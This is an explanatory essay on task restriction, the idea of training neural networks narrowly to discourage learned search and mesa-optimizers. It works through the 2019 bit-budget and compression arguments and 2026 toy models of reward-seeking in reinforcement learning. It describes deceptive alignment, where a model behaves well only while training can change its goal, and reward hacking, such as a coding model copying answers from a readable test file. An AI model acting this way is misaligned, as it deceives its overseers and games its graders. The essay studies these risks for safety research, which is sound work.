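# Narrow training data as a way to discourage general-purpose search in neural networks

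## The proposal and the terms it needs

Task restriction is a proposal in AI safety to train each neural network on tasks so narrow that it can do well with memorized answers or a few fixed rules. A general method of working out what to do would help little on such tasks, so training should be less likely to produce one. The aim is to avoid networks that have learned to search for ways of reaching a goal nobody chose. The idea comes from two sentences in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for such networks.

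### Fixed rules and search

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the network affects another. Developers feed the network examples, measure how wrong its outputs are, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months when training the largest models. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) contrast this process with ordinary software engineering, where people write the instructions by hand.

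A network's training distribution is the set of examples, tasks or environments it is trained on, together with how often each occurs. The base optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. It is usually gradient descent, which calculates the direction to change each weight to lower the error, then takes a small step in that direction. Hubinger and colleagues call it an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for settings that score well on an objective. The programmers specify this objective, which is called the base objective.

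The base optimizer scores a network's outputs, so how the network produces them matters only indirectly, and very different internal processes can give the same output. Tic-tac-toe is at the simple extreme. It has 5,478 legal positions, or 765 if rotations and reflections count as the same, and a short list of rules, such as completing a line if possible and blocking the opponent's line if necessary, is enough to play it perfectly. A network trained on the game can store those rules in its weights and apply whichever one fits. This is a task-specific policy, where a policy is a mapping from situations to actions. The network doesn't weigh alternatives during play because the rules were worked out during training.

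Chess has something like 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions, and nobody has a list of rules that plays it perfectly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that already existed when the paper came out in 2019, paired a neural network with a hand-written tree search, a routine that explores possible continuations and compares where they lead. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a network without such a routine, if one could train it to play chess well, would plausibly have to develop something like a tree search of its own. That would be learned search, meaning a procedure inside the trained weights that considers possible actions or outcomes and selects among them.

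Under the forum version of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues), a commenter immediately objected to the chess example, arguing that a large enough collection of rules of thumb could play chess well without search, and that AlphaZero would still be very good with its tree search switched off. A co-author replied that, as far as he knew, AlphaZero without tree search played at about the level of an International Master, which is strong but not superhuman, and that he suspected the network itself was already doing some search. Neither offered evidence about the network's internal workings, so the exchange settles little.

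*Searching for Search* (2022), an essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture, compares a memorized book of chess openings with a program that looks ahead through the consequences of moves. The program could be far shorter than the book and arrive at the same moves, but it needs more computation to run. This is a real constraint for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, because it can perform only a fixed number of steps for each prediction. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov argues more generally that training should not be expected to favour programs that search, because they waste computation and memory.

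Vendrov, answering the question *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, described a continuum from a depth-first search, which works through possible actions and evaluates each, to a thermostat, which goes directly from a reading to an action. Most trained networks presumably sit somewhere in between, which makes it harder than it sounds to test experimentally whether a network searches.

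### Mesa-optimizers and the wrong goal

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Behaviour alone does not make something an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did the optimizing. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer in this sense, and its objective is called the mesa-objective. The prefix "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", since a mesa-optimizer is one level below the base optimizer instead of one above.

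Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever the base optimizer happened to find that produced good scores in training. Hanada (2026) notes in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that the two objectives only have to agree on the training data. The 2019 paper gives the example of an agent trained to reach the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards there. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may skillfully navigate to the red objects.

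A network with memorized routes would most likely blunder about in the new maze, and someone would notice that it was broken. A mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective is more worrying because it would still navigate expertly, but toward something else. In deceptive alignment, the worst case that Hubinger and colleagues describe, it also models its own training and behaves well for as long as training could still change its objective.

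In 2019 they wrote that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether future ones would. They worried mainly about a system that pushes the world coherently towards an unsafe objective. They assumed that search produces this coherence, but granted in a footnote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for it. This assumption matters a good deal for task restriction, because if search is not necessary, a network kept free of it could still be dangerous.

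### The task-restriction passage

Developers who want to avoid a mesa-optimizer with the wrong goal can either try to give it the right goal or try not to produce a mesa-optimizer at all. Restricting the training tasks is meant to do the second. Hubinger and colleagues argued, partly with a small mathematical model, that diverse environments favour networks that search. They then suggested that developers might make mesa-optimizers less likely if they "keep the tasks on which AI systems are trained highly restricted". To do this, developers could replace a single general-purpose system with many individual AI services that together have the same capabilities, an idea the paper takes from the researcher Eric Drexler. They thought this might still be competitive with other approaches.

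That is the whole passage, and it is heavily qualified. Diverse environments "seem" to raise the probability of search, restriction "might" lower it, and services "might" be a way to restrict. No experiment supports the proposal, and the passage gives no indication of how much restriction is enough. The claim is also only about likelihood, so a narrowly trained network could still perform search.

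Later work has repeated the premise. Hanada's lecture notes say that a model facing a wide variety of inputs may do better to search for a good answer than to memorize one for each situation. *Institutional AI* (2026) is more confident than the original proposal, and treats it as established that base optimizers training complex models on diverse tasks favor compact algorithms with their own internal search. Neither adds an experiment to test this. Even if the premise is right, narrow training would not necessarily discourage search, since other pressures towards it could remain.

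### Three meanings of "narrow"

"Keep the tasks restricted" could mean limiting any of at least three quantities, and a developer can reduce one while leaving another very large.

Domain breadth is how many different kinds of task the training covers, and instance variation is how many different cases of one kind it covers. A network trained only on chess has the smallest possible domain breadth, but about 69 trillion different games are possible once each side has made five moves, so the network cannot memorize the right reply to every position. A company that builds a chess-only network has therefore restricted its tasks in the everyday sense, but has hardly restricted instance variation, which is what matters for memorization. Chess is one of the paper's examples of a domain where search is useful, because of its "diverse, branching nature".

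The reverse combination is possible too. A household robot could be trained on a hundred unrelated chores, each always done in the same room with every object in the same place. Its domain breadth would be considerable, but it could do all the chores by replaying a hundred recorded routines.

Hubinger and colleagues saw some of this difficulty. Their mathematical model counts the "instances" of an environment, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the count is vague, since one can divide an environment up at several levels. One environment might keep the same broad features while its details are random, and another might have two quite different categories of instance, with little variation within each. They could not say in general which is more diverse, and suggested holding every level but one constant and varying that one. This is sensible advice for an experimenter but less help to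 someone who wants to know whether a particular product is narrow.

Pretraining breadth is how broad a model's initial training data was, before any specialised training. It matters because developers now rarely build a specialised language model from scratch. As Bengio and colleagues describe the usual sequence, they first pretrain a model on billions or trillions of varied examples, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset such as a collection of radiological images. Suppose a firm fine-tunes such a model on tax forms. This last stage is about as narrow as training gets, since it covers one domain and the forms mostly resemble one another. But if pretraining produced learned search, the model still has it when fine-tuning begins, and whether fine-tuning removes it or merely leaves it unused has to be tested.

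Pretraining on text raises a further complication. The 2019 paper lists the presence of humans in a task as a separate reason to expect mesa-optimizers. People often act as optimizers, so a system that predicts what they do has to reason about optimization, and may be able to use the same machinery itself. The paper cautiously extends this point to any training data that humans generated, which includes nearly all the text a language model learns from.

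### Search in one domain and general-purpose search

Suppose a chess network does learn to search. It considers moves of chess pieces and picks the ones that lead to good positions, and it can do little harm with that. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about mesa-optimizers whose objectives and search procedures "generalize to the real world". This calls for a second distinction, between any learned search and search that works on many kinds of problem.

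John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (posted as johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It need not solve every possible problem, which would be computationally infeasible. The central property in his definition is retargetability, meaning that the same process can produce a plan for a different goal when given one. A route-finding program is a modest example. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can call itself on a smaller problem, such as Los Angeles to Sacramento, and build the long route out of short ones.

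Such a process can also build a plan one constraint at a time, instead of listing complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store starts with the tightest constraint, perhaps a full calendar, and finds a free hour. They can choose the shop later, because there are shops almost everywhere. They then realize that frozen food has to go straight home, so the free hour should be at the end of the day. This style of planning is "general-purpose" because a person can also use it to plan a holiday or a meeting.

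A retargetable search is not necessarily general-purpose. The route-finder accepts any pair of places as its goal but can't help with groceries. *Searching for Search* points out that even a system trained towards a single target can benefit from retargetable search if it splits the problem into parts, because each part has its own target. A chess network might therefore acquire a search that can aim at winning the queen or parrying a threat, but only within chess. According to johnswentworth, rules of thumb also tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps plan nearly any road trip but doesn't help moderate an online debate. To search across domains, a system needs a general way of making new rules of thumb. He describes one, which is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier version, and use the answer as a guide to the full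 problem.

He expected trained systems to develop general-purpose search because it is compact, with one reusable procedure replacing many special ones. He attached two conditions: that the network's architecture is expressive enough and that "the environment varies enough". Task restriction is meant to keep the second condition from being met. Vendrov commented that the essay had moved him substantially towards expecting learned search despite the computation it takes to run, though he still rejected the argument from compactness for the networks of the time.

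This distinction helps the proposal, because narrow training could fail to prevent search within one domain and still prevent general-purpose search, which matters most for safety. But each part of that hope needs its own evidence. Does reducing the variety of training tasks lead the base optimizer to a memorized policy, and if so, how few tasks are few enough? Does the effect depend on domain breadth or on instance variation? Does a network trained on only one game still search internally, and does that search stay within the game? Can fine-tuning meaningfully narrow a broadly pretrained model, or does the model retain its breadth internally? And if narrow training does work, how much capability does a developer have to give up?

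## The 2019 argument from diversity, run in reverse

The case for task restriction rests on an argument about how the work of finding a good policy is divided between training and the trained network. Only a tiny fraction of possible policies do well in a given environment. Hubinger and colleagues measure the work of finding them in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, so ten bits narrow it to about a thousandth. They hypothesize that reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. The base optimizer can supply them during training by tuning the network's rules, or the trained network can supply them while it runs by searching for a good action. They argue that varied training makes search the more efficient choice.

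The unit is easier to define than to measure. In the comments on the forum version by Hubinger and colleagues, one commenter asked how many times gradient descent could be said to halve anything. Another suggested using the fraction of all possible weight settings that do at least as well as the trained network. If one setting in 2<sup>100</sup> does that well, training supplied 100 bits. The second commenter conceded that comparing the sizes of infinite sets this way isn't strictly legitimate. Nobody can measure these quantities in a real training run, so the argument is better at showing the direction of the pressures than their strength.

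### The bit-budget model

Suppose an environment consists of N instances, each of which requires a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits available, where P is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. It can use some of them to build a search procedure into the network. Let x be the number of bits this procedure supplies each time the network runs, and f(x) the number of the P bits needed to build it.

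The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning rules for particular instances. No rule helps with more than one instance, so the base optimizer has to divide these bits among all N of them. Search escapes this division, because the network faces one instance at a time and can direct all x bits at it. Each instance therefore receives a total of

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Hubinger and colleagues assume that the base optimizer settles on the x that makes this total largest:

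x* = argmax<sub>x</sub> [(P − f(x))/N + x], with f(x) no greater than P.

The total equals P/N + x − f(x)/N, and P/N doesn't depend on x. If a network without search needs no extra training, so that f(0) = 0, search increases the total only when x is greater than f(x)/N. This means N has to be greater than f(x)/x, the average amount of training needed per bit of search.

Each training bit used to build search takes 1/N of a bit of tuning away from each of N task instances. With a million instances, that loss is only a millionth of a bit per instance, so even a search procedure that requires many training bits is worth building. With one instance, search is worth building only if it supplies more bits than were used to build it. Developers can therefore discourage search by restricting the task, because tuning alone does better when N is below the number of training bits needed for each bit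 that search supplies.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. Let P be 10,000 and let f(x) be 2,500 + x² for any x above zero. Any working search procedure uses at least 2,500 of the budget, and the x² term means each further bit of search uses more than the last. If the network searches, the best amount is x = N/2, as long as the budget is large enough.

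With 50 instances, tuning alone gives each one 10,000/50 = 200 bits. The best search procedure supplies 25 bits and takes 2,500 + 625 = 3,125 bits to build. That leaves 6,875 bits for tuning, or 137.5 per instance, so the total with search is 162.5 bits, which is worse than tuning alone. With 150 instances, tuning alone gives each one only 66.7 bits. A 75-bit search procedure takes 8,125 bits to build and leaves 12.5 bits of tuning per instance, for a total of 87.5, so search is better. The break-even point is exactly 100 instances.

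| Instances (N) | Bits per instance, tuning only | Bits per instance, best version with search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 | 752.5 |
| 50 | 200 | 162.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 150 | 66.7 | 87.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 86.6 |

In the last row, a search procedure of 86.6 bits uses the entire budget of 10,000, leaving the base optimizer nothing for tuning.

The total amount of training, P, matters little. At N = 50, tuning beats search by 37.5 bits, and the margin would be the same if P were a million, because P/N appears on both sides of the comparison. P affects the choice only by capping f(x). In this example, 2,500 bits or less is too little training to produce any search, and above 5,000 bits the break-even point stays at 100.

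This happens because the model treats every extra bit as useful, which is unrealistic. A network that already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly gains nothing from more bits. Suppose 60 bits were enough to solve any instance in the example. At N = 150, tuning alone supplies 66.7 bits, so the network would not need search, even though the formula selects it. If bits stop being useful past some point, a bigger training budget does help task restriction, because the base optimizer can tune rules for more instances before the budget runs short.

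The sharp break-even point also depends on the assumed start-up term of 2,500 in f(x). If f(x) were x², some search would be worthwhile at every N, and narrower training would reduce the amount of search but never eliminate it. So the model alone does not imply that sufficiently narrow training would exclude search. Experimenters have measured thresholds of roughly this kind in small transformers, independently of this formula.

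A footnote in the paper adds that x has a maximum, because a trained network has limited computing power when it runs. In the example, a limit of 20 bits would raise the break-even point from 100 instances to 145, since a small search procedure has to make up for the same start-up overhead. Developers who want less search could therefore limit computation at run time as well as the variety of the training tasks. Hubinger and colleagues also observe that developers in 2019 spent far more computation on training systems than on running them, which seemed to favour networks of finely tuned rules.

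### Objections to the assumptions

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that every instance needs a completely distinct policy, which is rarely true. A driver, for example, doesn't learn a new way of driving for each street. One commenter on the forum version pointed to pretraining, where the returns to shared training seem to increase with the number of tasks. The commenter's example was GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which did well on many tasks using the same prediction policy for all of them.

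In an essay on two kinds of optimization, Conjecture describes ordinary network training in similar terms. Training is "amortized", meaning that the base optimizer learns a single mapping from problems to solutions once, and the network then applies it to each new problem with little compute. Direct optimization works out an answer to each problem from scratch, as a tree search does. If one mapping serves many instances, the tuning should not be divided by N.

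N should count the distinct policies the environment requires rather than the instances. In the worked example, if the 150 instances fall into 50 groups of three and one policy works for each group, tuning supplies 200 bits per policy and again outperforms search.

This objection weakens the premise that diversity leads to search, because a network might handle great variety using a few widely shared rules. Narrow training would then still do no harm, but it would prevent less search because there would be less to prevent. However, the shared rules could themselves be a search procedure. Conjecture allows that the best way to produce the right answer to some problems may be to solve them directly, in which case amortized training would produce a network that does so.

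The prediction can also reverse depending on the level at which one divides the environment into instances, an issue raised in the footnote. Suppose a game has ten layouts with fifteen starting positions in each. Counting layouts gives N = 10 and a prediction of a memorized policy by a wide margin, while counting starting positions gives N = 150 and a prediction of search. Choosing between these counts requires knowing whether different starting positions need different policies, which depends on what sort of rules the network can represent.

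The model also assumes that f is independent of N, so a search procedure takes the same effort to build however varied the environment is. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. A commenter on the forum version called an earlier wording of this claim "blatantly false" unless the only optimizers were idealized ones such as AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Practical search procedures have knowledge of their domain built in.

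The commenter's example was SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a formula's variables makes the formula true. No known method solves all large cases efficiently. But if each clause contains only two variables, the problem becomes easy, and a program that exploits this is quite different from a general SAT solver.

Hubinger replied that the difficulty of obtaining a given amount of optimization certainly varies between environments, but he suspected that they differ more in how much optimization they need. He agreed to soften the footnote, which now says that this difficulty should be "relatively independent" of the environment. The commenter had the opposite intuition "quite strongly", and they did not discuss it further.

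The commenter's position matters for task restriction because narrowing the tasks could reduce f, the number of bits search needs up front, while also lowering N. Suppose f falls from 2,500 bits to 400 in a narrow domain because the procedure only has to handle easy, regular problems. The break-even point then drops from 100 instances to 40, and at N = 50 search now wins, by 204.5 bits to 200. The resulting procedure would be specialized, relying on the regularities that reduced f, and much less worrying than general-purpose search. The bit-budget model can't express this difference because it uses a single f for every kind of search.

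Another commenter questioned whether a learned search procedure would supply x useful bits at all. To search well, a system has to know which options it has, what each would lead to, and how good those results would be. AlphaZero's tree search works across all chess positions partly because its programmers gave it the exact rules of chess. OpenAI and DeepMind trained networks to play the video games Dota and StarCraft well without such a tree search, and the commenter took this as a sign that training did most of the optimization for those networks. This is suggestive but not conclusive because, as the commenter acknowledged, the networks might have been searching internally without anyone knowing.

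Finally, the formula assumes that the base optimizer picks the best value of x, whereas gradient descent changes the weights in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues call this issue "reachability". A search procedure may not improve performance until most of its parts are in place, so there may be no path of steady improvement to it. In that case, a network could still rely on tuned rules well past the break-even point. This would help task restriction, but unreliably, because nobody knows how large the effect is in a given network.

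### Compression and the single maze

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that compression favours learned search. In some tasks a good policy is very complicated, but base optimizers tend to favour simple ones. A search procedure can be a short description of a complicated policy, because the network only has to store how to find good actions, not the actions themselves. They expect the effect to be strongest where the details vary widely but one high-level strategy works throughout, as in chess, Go and shogi. A network trained to label random noise is at the other extreme, because the data has no regularities to compress and the network has to memorize the labels.

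So far this agrees with the bit-budget model. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* explains that even the most efficiently encoded table of memorized answers grows as entries are added, so with enough entries a program that computes the answers is shorter. Narrow training should therefore favor memorizing more, because fewer training cases need a shorter table.

But the paper's example shows that a task can favour search even when it is extremely narrow. A network receives a maze as input and has to output a path through it, but it trains on only one maze. If that maze is long and complicated, a list of every turn is long, while a general method for solving any maze is fairly short. A base optimizer that strongly prefers short descriptions might therefore produce a network that can solve all mazes, even though it trained on only one.

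Suppose the correct path through a maze passes 10,000 junctions, each with a choice of left or right that follows no pattern. Recording the path takes 10,000 bits. If a maze-solving procedure takes 3,000 bits to describe, it is less than a third as long. But if the path passed only 1,000 junctions, memorizing it would take 1,000 bits, fewer than the procedure.

In the bit-budget model this environment has N = 1, the smallest possible value, and in the worked example tuning is easily the better option there. The compression argument instead depends on how complicated the right behaviour is within each instance, which restricting the tasks does not change. A developer who trains a network to do one long, intricate job has restricted the tasks as far as possible but has not necessarily made memorization the simplest solution, so on this argument the training needs to be simple as well as narrow.

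The example relies on the network receiving the maze as input. If the network saw only a start signal, it would have to store the layout in its weights to be able to search it. For a maze without much pattern, this would take at least about as many bits as storing the list of turns, so search would lose its advantage. A developer could exploit this by withholding information that the memorized routine doesn't need, though a system that can't see its surroundings is of limited use.

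Hubinger and colleagues mention explicit penalties on complexity as one reason training may prefer short descriptions, and they cite evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. They also note that a network's size limits how complicated its behaviour can be, which pushes the base optimizer to compress. A small network on a narrow task may therefore be under more pressure to compress than a large one, which has room to memorize. But they expect larger networks to be able to represent more kinds of search procedure, so increasing a network's size could make search either more or less likely.

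Compression favours search, but limited running time discourages it, because search needs more computation than recalling memorized answers and each pass through a transformer has a fixed length. Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for short descriptions to favour mesa-optimizers and a preference for fast computation to disfavour them. Conjecture adds that a single pass cannot easily branch and repeat as a tree search does, and regards this as a considerable obstacle to powerful search within one pass.

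The fixed length of a single pass is less of an obstacle to search when a model runs several passes. A language model takes each word it writes as new input, so a search process could in principle extend over many words. Conjecture mentions scratchpads and other external memory as ways to carry information from one pass to the next. Language models that write out long reasoning before they answer have this opportunity, so the limit on a single pass is a weak defence against search in them.

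The paper illustrates both arguments mainly with biological evolution. Evolution had to spread its tuning over a huge range of circumstances, so plants ended up with simple fixed responses, while animals with nervous systems could work out what to do on the spot. Evolution also acts on brains only through DNA, a narrow channel that forces brain structure into a compressed form. The paper notes that gradient descent has no such channel because it adjusts each weight directly. The human case is therefore weaker evidence about neural networks than it first appears, particularly for the claim that compression produces search.

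### Why competence at many goals requires a world model

One objection to the bit-budget model was that search is useless to a system that can't predict what its options would lead to. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent competent at enough goals must have learned to make such predictions, whatever its architecture or training. They define a world model as an estimate, for each state and action, of how likely each possible next state is.

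The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, where the agent can always see which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the largest number of sub-goals in any of its sequences, and is unrelated to N, the number of instances. The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far its chance of achieving each goal can fall below the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, the agent's chance is at least 90% of the best possible.

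If an agent meets this standard for all goals up to depth n, its choices determine the probability p of any transition with an error of at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition that happens half the time, a perfect agent's choices at depth 51 determine the probability to within 0.1. At depth 501, the error is at most about 0.03. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate world model if its failure rate stays the same over long enough sequences.

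The proof works like a series of bets on a biased coin. Suppose a researcher wants to find the probability that a robot gets through a sticky door when it pushes. The researcher gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can press button A and then get through on at most k of its next 50 attempts, or press button B and then get through on more than k. A competent robot presses the button for the likelier alternative. The researcher repeats the question with increasing values of k and notes where the robot switches from B to A. If it switches at about 35, the door opens roughly 70% of the time.

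Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents did not meet the theorem's conditions, because each one failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem's formula gives.

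The theorem doesn't depend on domain breadth, because all its goals belong to a single environment. The proof needs only a small set of n either-or goals, not every goal up to depth n. A robot that never leaves its warehouse would therefore need a world model of the warehouse if it could reliably follow enough many-step instructions. Narrow training would limit what that model covers but would not remove the need for one.

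The main theorem does not cover agents that pursue only goals to be reached immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even a rough estimate of the transition probabilities from such an agent's behavior. The theorem also does not cover an agent with one fixed goal, because the extraction method has to compare what the agent does under several goals. So a developer who wanted to avoid a world model would do better to restrict how far ahead the system has to plan and how many goals it accepts than to restrict its subject matter.

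*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. It also shows that for deterministic agents in fully observed environments, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, whereas the original proof uses goals that combine a very large number of sequences.

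Cifuentes points out an odd consequence of extending the theorem to hidden states. Even if every state looks identical to the agent, the theorem still implies that an optimal agent's choices encode the environment's transition probabilities. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states, which the agent may reach without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly.

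A network can contain a world model, with the information needed for planning, without using it to search. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their method examines only the agent's choices, so in principle it would work equally well on an enormous table listing the right action for every situation and goal. Such a table would not be an optimizer under the definition used by Hubinger and colleagues, which depends on a system's internal workings.

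Cifuentes's proof contains an even clearer case. The optimal agent there chooses which of the two alternatives to attempt, then moves at random. It needs the right probabilities and some arithmetic to make that choice, but it never has to compare routes. It may still fail, but planning would not improve its chances.

LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* is the question of whether competent behaviour in agents implies a particular internal structure, usually one that includes a search procedure. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* leaves the answer open, and its author would find a disproof as exciting as a proof. Until someone settles the question, good performance on many goals is evidence that a network can predict its environment, but finding out whether it also searches requires examining its internals, as researchers have done with networks trained on chess and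 the puzzle game Sokoban.

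## Mathematical models of reinforcement learning on many environments

The 2019 argument was about whether varied training favours search. A 2026 version applies similar reasoning to reward-seeking, which means working out what a grader will score highly and acting on that. This version concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the base optimizer makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An environment is a kind of task together with its grader.

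Reward-seeking may or may not involve search. Suppose a coding model has learned to look for the file that contains the tests and write whatever passes them. It could do this by comparing many possible programs, or by following a fixed habit. In the comments on *Physics of RL*, the forum essay that sets out the new argument, one reader distinguished whether a system plans ahead from whether it treats the grading process as something it can influence. All four combinations are possible, so a network without search could still seek reward. Like general-purpose search, reward-seeking carries over from one environment to another, and the argument depends on this.

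### Two routes to reward

A model can earn reward without ever representing the idea of reward. In the extreme case it memorizes a good action for every situation in training. *Physics of RL* therefore sorts a model's attempts into two kinds, those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it relies on habits suited to the environment. Its average reward is

R = pS + (1 − p)L

where p is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, S is the average reward on those attempts (the "reward-seeking skill"), and L is the average reward on the rest (the "local skill"). The skill gap is S − L.

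Training changes p, S and L, and each has a learnability, a constant that sets how fast it responds. The essay keeps all three between 0 and 1 by writing each as a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, of an underlying variable that can take any value. Call these variables z, x and y, for p, S and L respectively. If training follows the slope of the average reward, they change as follows:

dz/dt = a<sub>p</sub> · p(1 − p)(S − L)

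dx/dt = a<sub>S</sub> · p · S(1 − S)

dy/dt = a<sub>L</sub> · (1 − p) · L(1 − L)

In the first equation, reward-seeking spreads as long as it earns more reward than local skill does. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, and the improvement slows as the skill nears a perfect score.

In a single environment, reward-seeking has to become common before the local skill overtakes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reward-seeking starts out in one attempt in a thousand, with S at 0.9 and L at 0.5. Reward-seeking works much better at first, but the model does it so rarely that training seldom reinforces it. The other 999 attempts improve the local skill. Once L passes 0.9, the gap is negative and training starts to suppress reward-seeking. If the two skills are equally learnable, reward-seeking becomes common in time only when a<sub>p</sub> is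 roughly 570 times a<sub>L</sub>.

Reward-seeking can also win without an initial advantage, if its skill improves so quickly with practice that it overtakes local skill.

### Adding environments

Now suppose there are n identical environments, and a fraction c of every update in one environment carries over to each of the others. The effective learnability is then

a[1 + (n − 1)c].

Each of the three quantities has its own c, so adding environments most speeds up the one that transfers best. If the tendency to reason about reward transfers completely and neither skill transfers at all, a<sub>p</sub> is effectively multiplied by n while a<sub>L</sub> stays the same. In the example, about 570 environments would then be enough for reward-seeking to win, even with all the learnabilities equal.

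*Physics of RL* calls the smallest such number the critical diversity. It depends on how common reward-seeking was at the start. If the model in the example initially sought reward in one attempt in 10,000, the critical diversity would be about 5,700 environments. A starting frequency ten times lower would make it ten times higher. This relation is a straight line on a log-log plot, and the essay's simulations also produce nearly straight lines.

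Real environments are not identical, so the essay also simulates up to 10,000 environments as points scattered in an abstract space, with less transfer between points that are further apart. Starting skills and learnabilities vary at random. More environments again meant more reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking had a skill advantage on average and transferred no worse than local skills. However, the simulations adjust the scale of the space so that the critical diversity is a convenient size. Only the slopes of the lines mean much, and a developer can't use the results to set a limit on the number of training environments.

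Read in reverse, the model supports task restriction under fairly specific conditions. With few environments, local skill wins if reward-seeking starts rare and local skill catches up before reward-seeking can spread. Restriction makes a difference if reward-seeking would have transferred between the omitted environments much better than local skill. If the environments are identical and both transfer equally well between them, adding more environments speeds up both equally and doesn't change which one wins.

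This suggests that variety across domains matters more here than variation within one. Habits learned on one level of a game probably help on the next, so training on a thousand levels may give reward-seeking little advantage. Training on a thousand unrelated tasks may give it a larger one, because the tasks may have little in common except their graders. In the 2019 bit-budget model, by contrast, variation within a single game could be enough to favour search.

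Training on one environment does not guarantee safety, however. For example, a very hard programming task might keep its tests in a file the model can read. The model can copy the expected answers from the file almost from the start, but it needs a great deal of practice to solve the problem honestly. Because this skill gap is large and closes slowly, reward-seeking wins even without diverse environments. A developer with only one environment would need to fix the grader.

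### What the toy model leaves out

*Physics of RL* says its assumptions may be unrealistic. It assumes that attempts fall into exactly two kinds, that transfers add up, and that practice at one skill never improves the other. The last assumption probably makes reward-seeking look less likely than it should. A model that has learned to program well can use that ability when trying to satisfy a grader, and the essay notes that reward-seeking would then win more easily.

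A commenter objected that the mathematical model ignores how hard skills are to acquire, and that including this difficulty could change the result in either direction. If one reward-seeking skill works in a thousand environments, it is much easier to acquire than a thousand local skills, so training should arrive at it however rare it was initially. But reward-seeking might be "parasitic on local skill". Even if a network can predict that its grader will test a sorting program, it still has to be able to write one, and once it can, reasoning about the grader is extra work that adds little. The second case seems more natural for tasks with good graders, while the first may fit tasks whose graders share a weakness.

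The same commenter considered defining reward-seeking as whatever generalizes across environments, but rejected the idea because arithmetic generalizes too. The mechanism in the toy model favours anything that transfers, so a developer who removes environments to discourage reward-seeking also removes some of the pressure to learn useful general skills.

Another commenter doubted that reward-seeking is more learnable than motives tied to a particular context. Thinking about reward could lead a model to try better strategies, but context-specific motives might make the best strategies in that context easier to notice and learn. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

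The result also depends heavily on the starting frequency p, which earlier training determines. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar effect in a different mathematical model, where the solution that training reaches can depend on which strategies the network happens to try first. Narrow reinforcement learning may therefore have little effect if a broadly pretrained network already reasons about graders often.

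Developers could try to lower p directly, for instance by removing information about graders from the pretraining data. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, tentatively supports removing knowledge of specific training environments but not general knowledge of how training works. Models that follow automated graders to the letter may currently do so only when they recognize one. If they knew less about graders, training might reinforce this behaviour as a general habit that extends to work for people. Puria presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. Narrow training raises the same worry, because making one motive less likely does not determine which motive replaces it.

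### Accounting for the spread of traits

The toy model assumes its quantities instead of measuring them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to be measurable. A trait is any tendency whose frequency researchers can track, such as reward-seeking. The framework breaks down the change in a trait's frequency during reinforcement learning into the training pressures that cause it. Van der Weij and colleagues verified it empirically across several training pipelines and models.

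It predicts that, with computation held fixed, more varied training should favour strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. This is plausible for the same reason as in the bit-budget model. Spreading a fixed budget over more environments leaves less practice for each local skill, while a strategy that transfers completely still benefits from all the training.

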